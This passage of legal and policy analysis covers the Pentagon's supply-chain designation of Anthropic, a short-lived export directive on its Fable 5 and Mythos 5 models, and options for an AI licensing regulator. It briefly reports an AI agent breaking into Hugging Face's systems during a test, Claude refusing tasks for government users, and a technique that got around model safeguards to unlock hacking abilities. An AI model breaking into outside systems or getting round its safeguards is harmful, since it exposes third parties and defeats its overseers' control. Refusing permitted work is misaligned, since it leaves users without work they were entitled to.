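In the Washington case, by contrast, three judges refused on 8 April to suspend the designation under the 2018 act while they considered it. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the military obtains AI during an active conflict. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported that they nevertheless agreed Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm" and set an early hearing for 19 May.

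The Pentagon reaffirmed its decision on 3 June. Anthropic filed a second petition in case the first no longer covered the decision, according to Foretek (2026), *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*. The court joined the two petitions.

On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that a company can "manipulate" a product without intending harm. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority reasoned that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, that this changes how the product works, and that the statute concerns what a supplier does to a product rather than why.

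The government's security case is strongest on reliability. A commander needs to know beforehand whether a system will work, and Anthropic both wanted to restrict Claude and was able to build restrictions into it. Katsas found it reasonable for the department to worry that a "critical defense system" relying on Claude might "fail to engage" (quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*). He pointed to tasks that Claude had refused for government users, and to a dispute over whether the contract allowed its use in an overseas operation. Michael also told the California court that, in a December meeting, Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to a red line.

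The examples are weaker than the general point. The refusals in the California record happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial Claude instead of the government version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix them. Anthropic had also told the Pentagon, before the designation, that it did not object to Claude's use in the disputed operation. The government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use. The court thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

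Katsas also rejected the constitutional claims. He found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI policy, and that prompt notice with a chance to object afterwards was enough. In its later petition, Anthropic said the majority had excused gaps in the procedure on the ground that an earlier hearing would not have changed Hegseth's decision, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Lin had concluded the opposite about the section 3252 designation, reasoning that Hegseth might have changed his mind if he had known how the technology worked.

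Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She wrote that under the majority's reading, a contractor must accept the secretary's demands or risk being called a national security threat. She thought Congress meant the law for dangers such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not for an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product.

The two courts' readings of the statutes are compatible, because the statutes use different words. Their findings about motive are harder to reconcile. They differ partly because Lin was also judging the government-wide ban and the ban on contractors' private dealings, which no worry about weapons systems could justify, while the D.C. Circuit was judging only an exclusion from the department's own supply chain. A buyer has an obvious reason to turn down a product that will not do what it wants, but the department could have done that without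 calling Anthropic a security risk. The D.C. Circuit's answer does little to explain why the department needed the label.

The September ruling matters more to contractors than Lin's because they must still treat the order under the 2018 act as binding in their Pentagon work, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing, arguing that the panel had turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" against every government contractor, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. In the latest known step, the government urged the full court on 18 November to refuse, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*.

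### The export directive of 12 June

The second episode was much shorter. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, including foreigners in the United States and its own foreign employees. The company could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it announced that evening that it was removing access for everyone.

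Export-control law lets the Commerce Department send a company an "is-informed" letter, telling it that it needs a licence for particular exports even if no published rule requires one. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter to Anthropic relied on two provisions. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other, in the department's regulations, covers items that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

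The department stretched the export rules in two ways. It treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, as distinct from the model's source code or its weights (the numbers that training produces), which it had never done before. It also treated using a model over the internet as an export. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or code is transferred, and those opinions were still on its website. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have that power.

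The government could defend the form of the order by citing the 2018 act, which expressly mentions informing a person that a licence is required as one kind of interim control. But the act applies that control to technologies that the government has identified through a process involving several agencies and public comment, and the department would have had to show that these models qualified.

#### How dangerous were the models?

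Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models, according to a Reuters report relayed by Kim (2026) in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*. Press reports added that an American company had warned senior officials about a way around the safeguards. This workaround could give users the models' full hacking abilities, including finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them.

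Anthropic thought the government had misunderstood. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said that the letter gave no specific details of the concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. The technique, as Anthropic understood it, amounted to asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the technique exposed a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities. The company said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find such flaws without any trick. It argued that if this were enough to recall a model, no developer could release a new one.

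The government still had good reason to worry. Anthropic had said that perfect safeguards are probably impossible for now and that someone would probably find a much broader way around them eventually. Anthropic was also judging the safety of its own product, based on the demonstration it had seen. If a hostile intelligence service could gain access to the models' full abilities, a hearing would give that service several weeks to use them. Mayer Brown doubted much of the legal argument but accepted that the fear of foreign military intelligence had a factual basis in public information.

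The order's scope is harder to defend. Fear of Chinese and Russian spies does not explain a licence requirement for a Canadian office worker, and Mayer Brown called the worldwide rule unprecedented. If Anthropic was right about the other models, a determined spy could have switched to one of them. Whether it was right depends on what the technique could do beyond the demonstration, which no court examined.

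The department began easing the controls after two weeks. On 26 June Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Fable 5 remained unavailable until the department ended the controls on 30 June, the date given in Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*.

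#### The customer's lawsuit

Anthropic complied and worked to restore access. A customer, Legion LegalTech, sued over the order. Legion is an American company with employees in Canada, and it had built its platform on Fable 5. It filed the suit in Washington on 23 June, asking a judge to cancel the order, and signalled that it would also seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) reported Legion's argument that the department had gone beyond what the Export Control Reform Act and other laws allow. Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to its lawyers in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The legal questions are therefore still open.

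### Why export controls mostly escape the APA

Legion would have faced an obstacle that Anthropic did not face in California. Section 1762 of the Export Control Reform Act (50 U.S.C. § 4821) exempts the government's functions under the act from nearly all of the APA, including the sections on public comment, hearings and licences. It also exempts them from sections 701 to 706, which let people challenge agency decisions in court and contain the arbitrary-and-capricious test.

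A company that gets a letter like Lutnick's therefore cannot use the APA to argue that the department's reasons were weak, that it ignored the evidence or that it should have considered a milder measure. The main exception is civil penalties, which the department can impose only after a formal hearing. A developer that defied the letter might get a hearing that it would not get by complying, but it would also risk criminal charges.

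In *United States v. Bozarov* (1992), which concerned a similar clause in an earlier export law, a federal appeals court said that courts could still hear constitutional claims and claims that an official had exceeded the power Congress gave. The objection that remote access is not an export is a serious claim of the second kind. But without the APA, a challenger generally has to show that the official plainly overstepped, which is much harder than showing that a decision was badly reasoned. Even Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the President had clearly exceeded his powers.

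If Hegseth had acted under a law with the same exemption, Lin could still have ruled on free speech and due process. But she could not have used her findings about the missing alternatives, the shifting explanations and the wrong official writing the risk assessment to support an APA claim.

### The two episodes compared

| | Supply chain designation | Export directive |
|---|---|---|
| Standard applied | Risk that a supplier may sabotage, subvert or (under the 2018 act) manipulate a system | Risk that foreign military intelligence may use the models |
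| Notice | A threat three days before the public orders, but no chance to answer the evidence | A letter that applied on the evening it arrived |
| Reasons | A four-page memo, which Anthropic saw only after suing | A general statement of the risk, then verbal evidence |
| Access to a court | APA review in California; direct review in the D.C. Circuit | No APA review; constitutional claims and claims of excess power |
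| Time to relief | 17 days from lawsuit to injunction in California; none in Washington by December | 18 days until the department lifted the controls itself |

The 17 days ended in March when a judge stopped the government, while the 18 days ended in June when the department voluntarily reversed its decision. If it had not, the models might have stayed off for as long as Legion's case lasted. The 17 days were also not typical of courts. The D.C. Circuit took 200 days to reach a decision on closely related facts, and it ruled against Anthropic.

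In both episodes, Anthropic learned the details late or not at all. A need for secrecy may sometimes justify this, but it was not the reason in the supply chain case, where the government later filed its entire record in public.

These cases show what officials can do with laws that Congress wrote for other purposes. They are weak evidence of how often officials get such decisions wrong, because both involve one company that was already in a dispute with the administration. They also cannot show whether protection from dismissal would have helped. Hegseth and Lutnick are cabinet secretaries, whom the President can dismiss at will and whom nobody proposes to protect, and the President gave the first order himself in February. A smaller developer might have fared worse. Anthropic could afford two lawsuits at once and could show a judge that it might lose billions of dollars in revenue.

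### Is there already a licensing system?

The June events led to the claim that the United States now has a de facto licensing system for frontier models, even though a clause in Trump's executive order disclaims one. The claim has considerable support. For 18 days Anthropic needed a federal licence to offer two of its models to foreigners, and in practice to offer them to anyone. When access partly reopened on 26 June, Anthropic said the government had approved deploying Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure.

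The same day, another developer announced that it had shown its new models to the government. At the government's request, it was releasing them first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. It called this a "short-term step" while the two sides worked out a repeatable process.

But under a licensing system, developers know who must apply, what they must prove and when they will get an answer. In June the government had published no threshold, test or deadline, and a company that heard nothing from it was free to release its model. The department could have come closer to a licensing system by publishing a control on every model with certain abilities, which Mayer Brown suggested as a next step.

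The government's power is better described as the ability to halt a model, plus the influence it gained by doing so once. The other developer agreed to a staged release voluntarily, but it did so two weeks after the Commerce Department had shut down a competitor's best models with a letter.

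## The case for a regulator the President cannot freely dismiss

In the summer of 2026, technology executives complained that the government's moves to slow the release of new models were ad hoc. Claims Journal (2026) reported that by July the White House was reviewing a plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop, for an independent body to vet models. The body would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), whose members the President can now dismiss, so its independence would be limited. Many supporters of a licensing agency have wanted a more independent regulator, whose head could refuse the President without being dismissed.

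### Favours, investments and elections

Unlike most regulation, which applies to a whole industry, a licence decision applies to one company. A refusal could cost that company billions of dollars and send its customers to a rival. Sotomayor opened her dissent in *Slaughter* by arguing that some decisions should not depend on who is "disfavored or owed a favor by those in office". A President who can dismiss the regulator at will may not have to ask for a refusal, because the regulator can guess what the President wants.

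Courts would struggle to catch politically motivated licensing decisions. Anthropic won in California partly because the Pentagon had complained in a memo about the company's behaviour in the press. A licensing agency could cite safety tests, and most frontier models will do badly on some of them, so an official with a political motive could write a respectable technical explanation for refusing a licence. Favours are even harder to challenge, since a company that gets its licence has no reason to sue. Supporters of independence therefore want to protect the decision-maker before any decision is made.

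Justice Gorsuch voted with the Supreme Court majority in *Slaughter* but worried about how the President's powers over different agencies might combine. He wrote that a business out of favour might fend off one agency's investigation, then face a hostile rule from a second agency and a prosecution based on a third agency's rule. Control over AI licences would give the President another such power. The government also has a financial interest in the industry. *The Shareholder President*, a law review article, recounts that in August 2025 the government announced it was taking 10% of the chipmaker Intel, becoming its largest shareholder. A President might therefore be able to dismiss a regulator whose decisions affect the value of the government's shares.

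Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at Yale, argues in *AI has no future without credible regulation* (2026) that companies can plan around rules they dislike, but not around rules that change every four years or on a President's whim. Consider a commission of five members with five-year terms, one of which ends each year. A new President would not appoint a majority until the third year if the members were protected from dismissal, but could dismiss all five on the first day if they were not. Protection slows policy changes without preventing them, and Sotomayor herself noted that the FTC's priorities had shifted from one administration to the next.

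The argument about elections resembles the one for an independent central bank. In *Cook*, Justice Jackson cited former Treasury secretaries who thought politicians have an incentive to favour short-term growth over stable prices. Politicians would have a similar incentive to avoid refusing a licence, because a refusal immediately reduces sales and angers investors, while nobody sees the accident it prevented.

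Independence might also help with hiring. A government agency cannot match the industry's pay, so it has to offer researchers a mission and some prestige. Mukunda doubts that anyone would leave a $1.5 million job for a $150,000 one if a President could overrule their findings by dismissing people. He points out that a personnel policy completed in February 2026 lets the administration strip job protection from 50,000 civil servants who influence policy, possibly including those who run the safety tests.

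The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is the best counterexample. It decides which medicines may be sold, and since 1988 the President has appointed its head and been able to dismiss that person at will. MacCarthy (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court's Decision in Trump v. Slaughter is Misguided* that political leaders have nonetheless left the FDA's decisions to specialists out of custom, and he expects the ruling to change little. But he accepts that this administration may abandon the custom, and a new AI agency would have no such custom when it started.

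### Who has proposed it

Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, announced the best-known version on 8 September 2023. Blumenthal called it the first "tough, comprehensive legislative blueprint" for AI protections, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). The one-page outline from Blumenthal's office would require developers of advanced general-purpose models to register with "an independent oversight body". To get a licence, a developer would need programmes for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing data and reporting incidents. The body could audit applicants, and its staff would face strict conflict-of-interest rules. Three months earlier, the executive director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) had told a House committee that the country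 might need a new agency to license AI software, according to CSET's commentary on the framework.

*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a proposal from the campaign group ControlAI, would take the AI Safety Institute (since renamed CAISI) out of the Commerce Department and put it under a commission with staggered terms and a near-even split between the parties. Developers would need a licence to train any model using more than 10^25 computing operations. A separate board of experts could order a dangerous model shut down.

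Neither document mentions protection from dismissal. ControlAI's model is the SEC. As Gorsuch noted, the SEC's statute has never contained such protection, though for decades people assumed that a President could not dismiss a commissioner without cause. Congress could therefore still pass either proposal much as written, but the agency would be less independent than its designers probably expected.

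Wilf-Townsend (2026) argues in *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation* that *Slaughter* ruled out one of the most popular ideas in AI governance. Mukunda agrees that the ruling makes a non-partisan expert agency "functionally impossible", but still urges the industry to campaign for the closest thing to one it can get. An essay in The Bulwark does not treat the end of independent agencies as settled either, and describes a pending bill on crypto markets as a test of whether Congress will resist. Several designs might still give a regulator some independence from the President, although each involves a trade-off.

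### Claiming the Federal Reserve's exception

The most ambitious plan would create a board modelled on the Federal Reserve, with long terms, protection from dismissal, and full power to grant or refuse licences and halt models. The board need not work more slowly than any other.

The Supreme Court wrote in *Cook* that the central bank need not be "trapped in amber", and that it is enough for the modern bank to be consistent with the principles behind the early national banks. A lawyer for the AI board could use this passage to argue that the founders' principle was broader than money, and that they put a certain kind of power out of politicians' reach because they saw that politicians would misuse it for short-term gain.

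But the same paragraph states the principle in terms of monetary policy, and the Court did not guarantee that even the Federal Reserve could take on unrelated powers. Mukunda thinks AI needs an independent regulator more than interest rates do, but concedes that the exception will not cover an AI regulator. This design would probably fail its first legal challenge.

### A separate tribunal

Congress could instead split the work between an agency under the President, which would write the rules and propose licence refusals, and a tribunal of judges protected from dismissal, which would decide whether those refusals stand. Workplace safety enforcement is already split roughly this way. The Labor Department issues citations, and a separate commission hears employers' objections.

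In *Slaughter* the Court did not decide whether the President can freely dismiss judges on bodies such as the Tax Court, saying that they raise a "different set of questions". It also left in place *Wiener v. United States* (1958), which protected a member of a commission that only decided war claims. But *Wiener* relied on *Humphrey's*, which is no longer good law, and Roberts counted the FTC's in-house judging among its executive powers. Sotomayor asked what could then justify an exception for tribunals, and the Court did not answer. The Regulatory Review's *Preserving the Adjudicative Capacity of Non-Article III Tribunals* (2026) treats the question as open even for the Tax Court.

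The tribunal's chances would improve if it closely resembled a court, hearing disputes between a developer and the government, with no power to make rules or start cases. It could then stop the agency from refusing a licence without any basis in the evidence, but not from licensing a dangerous model made by a friend of the President, because nobody would appeal. Congress could fix that by letting someone else appeal, such as a state attorney general, though this would expose every approval to a challenge.

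The tribunal would add a hearing to each disputed case, which might take weeks if Congress set a deadline and many months if it did not. Congress would also have to specify in the statute whether the developer may release the model in the meantime.

### Protecting an official inside a department

An inferior officer has a better legal claim to protection from removal than a commissioner does. In *United States v. Perkins* (1886), the Navy had discharged a cadet engineer in peacetime because it had no work for him, although Congress had forbidden such dismissals. The Court ruled for the engineer, holding that when Congress lets a department head appoint an inferior officer, it may also limit that officer's removal. A century later, in *Morrison*, the Court extended the idea to the independent counsel. The Congressional Research Service considers the status of both cases unsettled after *Slaughter*,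 in which the Court approvingly quoted Madison's view that even the "lowest officers" should depend on the President. The government's lawyer accepted at the hearing that the logic of the government's position extends to inferior officers.

If *Perkins* remains good law, Congress could have the Commerce Secretary appoint a licensing director whom the Secretary may dismiss only for cause. But the director would have to qualify as an inferior officer, and two recent cases make that harder.

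In *Arthrex*, the Commerce Secretary appointed patent judges who could cancel a patent, and no superior could reverse them. The Court held that inferior officers cannot have such final authority. It gave the head of the patent office the power to review the judges' decisions and left their protection from dismissal in place.

*Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* (2025) was about a panel of medical experts whose recommendations determine which preventive treatments insurers must cover free of charge. The Court found its members to be inferior officers because the health secretary could dismiss them at will and block their recommendations. The Court did not read the statute's statement that members should be "independent" as protection from dismissal, and the same word in the Blumenthal–Hawley outline would probably not provide that protection either.

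If the licensing director is protected from dismissal, the Secretary would therefore need the power to overturn every licence decision. The protection would still change how a President has to interfere. The director could refuse a licence and publish the reasons, and the Secretary would have to sign a reversal and defend it. A director who could be dismissed at will might never write the refusal. The review would add little delay if the statute gave the Secretary, say, two weeks.

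Even this may be too much to protect. The Court has described the exception as covering officers with limited duties and no policy authority, and deciding whether the country's most capable models may go on sale is not a limited duty. Congress would take less legal risk by protecting the official who runs the tests and certifies the scores, and leaving licensing decisions to someone the President can dismiss. The developer would then know whether its model had passed before any politician decided whether to license it.

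For-cause protection for officials below the agency head helps only if courts enforce it, because the President can have the agency head dismiss a subordinate (National Law Review, *Supreme Court Rules That Independent Agency Commissioners Can Be Terminated*, 2026). If the for-cause clause is valid, a dismissed official could at least sue, and the agency head would have to give a cause.

### A body that only investigates

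Roberts wrote that Congress may create independent agencies "to assist it with its functions", provided that it does not "foist" them on the President. On that basis, Congress could create an AI inspectorate that reports to it. The inspectorate could test models, investigate accidents, publish its findings and testify, but it could not refuse a licence, impose a fine or sue anyone.

The opening for such a regulator is narrow. National Law Review's *Supreme Court Expands Presidential Control Over Independent Agencies* (2026) also reaches this conclusion. Sotomayor lists the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical disasters, among the bodies likely to come under the President's control. Congress would do better to place the inspectorate in the legislative branch, alongside the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending.

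*Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) is an obstacle to giving the inspectorate's reports legal force. Congress had told the head of its audit office to calculate budget cuts that the President then had to make. The Court struck this down because Congress could remove that official, who was in effect carrying out a law. A rule that automatically barred the release of any model the inspectorate marked as unsafe would have the same problem.

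This design does not delay the developer, who can release the model whatever the inspectorate thinks. If the developer refused access before release, the inspectorate might have to wait and test the public version, or ask a congressional committee to issue a subpoena. Publishing the inspectorate's findings would still put some pressure on the developer, since customers and insurers read safety reports and CAISI's have stopped appearing.

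### Votes, vacancies and terms

Congress can also leave the President free to dismiss commissioners but make dismissals less useful. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a quorum (a minimum number of members present) and supermajority votes, so that the President's party would need support from the other side. It notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned general rules of procedure for agencies.

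*Slaughter* contains some support for this. Roberts discussed an early commission that included the Vice President and the Chief Justice. The President could remove either from the commission but could not put another Vice President or Chief Justice in the empty seat. Roberts saw no constitutional problem, because the President would still be responsible for the remaining members.

A fixed term offers much less. The Court explained in *Cook* that a term without protection from dismissal is only a "ceiling" on an official's time in office. The President can dismiss the official at any time, and the official has no right to notice or a hearing. Rules that reserve seats for the other party may not survive either, and they achieve little if the President leaves those seats empty, as at the FTC.

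A licensing board could have five members, three from the President's party and two from the other. Developers would need a licence to release a frontier model, and refusing one would take four votes. With all five seats filled, the President's allies could not refuse a licence to a disfavoured developer without a vote from the other party. But any two members could block a refusal, so the rule would protect developers from reprisals more effectively than it would protect the public from licences granted as favours.

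If the President dismisses the two members from the other party, the remaining three cannot produce the four votes needed to block a model, however dangerous it is. If the law also treats 90 days without a decision as approval, every model will be approved.

If the law instead requires a majority to vote for approval, the result may be worse. The three members can license a friend's model by three votes to none and leave a rival's application undecided indefinitely. The rival then cannot release its model even though the board never voted to refuse it, so the four-vote rule no longer protects anyone.

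Congress could leave the President little to gain from emptying seats by making a published test decide each licence unless four members vote otherwise. A model that passes would get its licence after 90 days, and one that fails would be refused. With two of the five seats vacant, the board could not make an exception in either direction. But if a safe model failed because of a faulty question, its developer would have to wait until the Senate confirmed a fourth member, and then all four would have to agree. The board also could not stop a model that passed but turned out to have a new and alarming ability. Emergency orders would need a lower threshold, which would let the President's three allies act alone.

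Such vacancies are a practical problem. Trump's dismissal of Gwynne Wilcox from the National Labor Relations Board in January 2025 left the board with two members, one short of a quorum.

### A state regulator

The rule in *Slaughter* comes from Article II, which concerns the President, so it does not bind the states. California could create an AI regulator whom its governor may dismiss only for cause, if its own constitution allows this. The regulator could in principle refuse licences and impose fines, and developers would find it hard to give up such a large market.

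California and New York already have laws on frontier models. By June 2026 Illinois was close to enacting a similar one, the only one of the three to require outside audits, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The federal bill discussed in that paper would override state laws "specifically regulating the development of" an AI model, and it counts everything a developer does before deployment as development. It would clearly override a state licence to train a model, but might not override a licence to sell one.

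The FTC, which the President now controls, may also try to override state laws without a new statute. Days after *Slaughter*, it issued a policy statement asserting that its existing powers could displace certain state AI laws, while conceding that its statute does not expressly say so (Branch 2026, *The Federal Trade Commission After Trump v. Slaughter*).

One state can act quickly, but a developer that needs approval from several might have to wait for the slowest. A state would also struggle to judge risks that depend on classified information. The Blumenthal–Hawley outline makes a more modest suggestion, to consider letting state attorneys general enforce the federal law. Most states elect their attorney general, so neither the President nor the governor can simply dismiss one. If a developer released a model without a licence and the federal regulator did not act, a state could sue.

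### Dependence on Congress or industry

Opponents reply that an agency shielded from the President depends more on Congress, which sets its budget, holds hearings and can rewrite its statute. Roberts supported this point in *Slaughter* by citing an article Justice Kagan wrote as a professor in 2001. Some of the designs above would add to Congress's power. For example, if the licensing board cannot act with two seats empty, senators who dislike the regulator can disable it by refusing to confirm anyone.

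Congress can also influence a regulator, but its influence is harder to use against one company. A President can dismiss a commissioner alone and immediately, whereas cutting a budget or changing a law takes majorities in both chambers and usually the President's signature. A committee chair can still pressure a regulator in private, so the statute should require the agency to publish its contacts with both members of Congress and the White House about pending applications.

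Industry influence is the greater danger. Gorsuch cited the example of William Humphrey, who joined the FTC after losing a Senate race. His main qualifications seem to have been party loyalty and close ties to lumber companies that an FTC investigation had embarrassed. Protection from dismissal would have kept someone like him in office for seven years.

Mukunda replies with the example of the Federal Aviation Administration, which relaxed its oversight of Boeing after the company lobbied for the change. Two crashes later killed 346 people. The agency is part of the Transportation Department, so being close to the President did not prevent industry from capturing it. Capture is a risk whether or not the President can freely dismiss a regulator's head, and conflict-of-interest rules like those in the Blumenthal–Hawley outline would help in either case.

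ControlAI's funding plan would make the danger worse. It suggests funding the regulator through fees from the companies it regulates, as the FDA does. The FDA collects from many drug makers, but only a handful of companies build frontier models, so each would supply a large part of the agency's income. If the agency expected a refused applicant to stop paying, it would have a reason to approve the application. Congress could weaken that incentive by charging the same fee whatever the decision and sending the money to the Treasury, but then the regulator would depend on Congress for its budget again.

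## The case for a regulator that answers to the President

The leading frontier-AI bills in Congress would give the power to block a dangerous model to officials whom the President can dismiss. The Supreme Court's decision in *Slaughter* left the bills' sponsors little choice. But some lawyers preferred this arrangement long before the ruling, because it lets voters hold the President responsible for regulators' decisions and lets the President settle disputes between departments.

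### Knowing whom to blame

Suppose an independent commission licenses a model in March, and in October criminals use it to shut down a chain of hospitals. The previous President appointed all three commissioners who voted for the licence. The current President can truthfully say that he or she opposed the licence and had no power to stop it. The previous President has retired, and the commissioners never stood for election. If the Commerce Secretary had granted the licence, the President would not have this excuse, because he or she could have dismissed the Secretary at any time.

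Roberts relied on this argument in *Slaughter*. It dates back to the debate over ratifying the Constitution, when Hamilton warned in *The Federalist* that having more than one person in charge of the executive "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility".

The best-known modern version is *Presidential Administration* (2001), the article by Elena Kagan that Roberts cited. She wrote it as a Harvard professor after working in Bill Clinton's White House. It describes how Clinton published orders to agencies about which rules to write, then announced the results as his own. In 1995, for example, he announced the Food and Drug Administration's plan to restrict the marketing of cigarettes to children.

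Kagan thought presidential control made government more accountable, because the public can more easily see where a decision came from when the President directs it than when it emerges from deep inside an agency. A President also needs support from the whole country, while an agency left alone hears mostly from the industry it regulates and a few congressional committees. Kagan thought a President could also push slow agencies to act and make different agencies work towards the same goals.

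As a justice, Kagan joined the dissent in *Slaughter*, which is consistent with her earlier argument. She had argued that presidential control is usually good policy but that Congress may still choose an independent agency, a choice the majority took away.

Kagan's argument also depends on the President acting openly, since voters can't judge a President for actions they never hear about. That did not always happen in 2026. The White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, and informal negotiations ended both this restriction and the one on Anthropic's models within weeks. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) cites the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who call this "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than ordinary rules. Kagan's reasoning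 therefore supports a statute requiring a named official to sign each order and publish the reasons, much more than it supports the government's conduct that summer.

### Emergencies and secrets

A Secretary can sign an order within minutes. A five-member commission needs three votes, and federal law normally requires it to announce a meeting a week ahead, although a majority can vote to meet sooner. The delay could matter if an AI agent were already breaking into other companies' computers. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had done this to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

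But a single official can decide quickly even if the President cannot dismiss them. After the Three Mile Island reactor accident in 1979, the government gave the chair of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission the power to act alone in an emergency. The chair kept the same protection from dismissal as the other members. Congress could have copied this arrangement for AI if the Supreme Court had decided *Slaughter* the other way.

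The need to coordinate departments is a better reason for presidential control. Suppose hackers are using a model that the Pentagon is also using in a military operation. The Commerce Secretary wants to suspend the model, but the NSA wants it left running so that the agency can watch the hackers. The President can hear all three and decide. If an independent commission had the power to suspend the model, it could ignore the NSA and the Pentagon, or they could refuse to tell it what they knew.

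Pending bills could make such disputes more common. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes one that would let the Homeland Security Department order the slowdown or shutdown of powerful AI systems after consulting Commerce and intelligence officials. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it two days after the Hugging Face disclosure. The bill might not have covered that breach, which began during a structured test of a model OpenAI had not released. Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, would give the Commerce Secretary sole federal authority to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophe. If Congress passed both bills without reconciling them, Homeland Security and Commerce would both claim the power to restrict dangerous models.

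Much of the evidence about dangerous models is also secret. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, argues that private testers lack the security clearances and capacity to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The Supreme Court has said that the President's control over classified information comes mainly from the Constitution, so even an independent commission would depend on the President's intelligence agencies for much of its information.

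Nuclear power shows the limits of this argument. In 1974 Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission, putting weapons work in an agency under the President and reactor licensing in the independent Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Reactors have obvious military significance, yet for half a century the President was not supposed to freely dismiss the officials who licensed them. Civilian and military AI are harder to separate because the same model can write a company's software and find flaws in a foreign army's software. Still, the case for presidential control is much stronger for a decision that rests on secret intelligence than for one about whether a model passed a published test.

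### Four bills

Senator Mitt Romney, a Republican, and a bipartisan group of colleagues introduced an early version of these bills in December 2024. It would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department to deal with chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber risks from the most advanced models. It would also have had Congress declare that the government should address extreme risks while keeping American AI companies ahead of foreign adversaries and leaving room for new companies. The bill expired when that Congress ended in January 2025, but the idea of putting the office in the Commerce Department outlasted it.

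*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three successors, all of which would create a regulator in that department. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, going by the date on the press release carried by Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has revised the FRONTIER Act, which she and Republican Jay Obernolte launched in July. The fourth bill is the American AI Security Act, which Gottheimer introduced on 10 November with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican.

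| Bill | Who decides | Appointment and dismissal | What the government may block | If the government does not answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | The Senate must confirm a head whose decisions are final; at-will removal | Release of an advanced model without approval | The model stays off the market, unless the law sets a deadline |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | The Commerce Secretary | The President appoints with Senate consent; at-will removal | Release of a model that seems unacceptably dangerous; an emergency halt is also possible | The Secretary must act to block a model, but the developer must still meet federal standards |
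| FRONTIER Act (July text) | The Commerce Secretary for emergency orders; an Under Secretary for rules and auditors' licences | The Secretary as above; the Secretary appoints the Under Secretary and can normally dismiss him or her at will | Development, release or internal use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | The developer may proceed, because it needs no approval |
| American AI Security Act | The NSA for reviews; the Commerce Department for rules | The President appoints both heads with Senate consent; at-will removal | Release before an NSA review or, generally, without following its recommendations | The developer may release the model after the deadline |

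The entries on dismissal follow from the Constitution's default rule of at-will removal. For example, Trump dismissed the NSA's director, General Timothy Haugh, in April 2025 without giving a public reason.

#### Approval or silence

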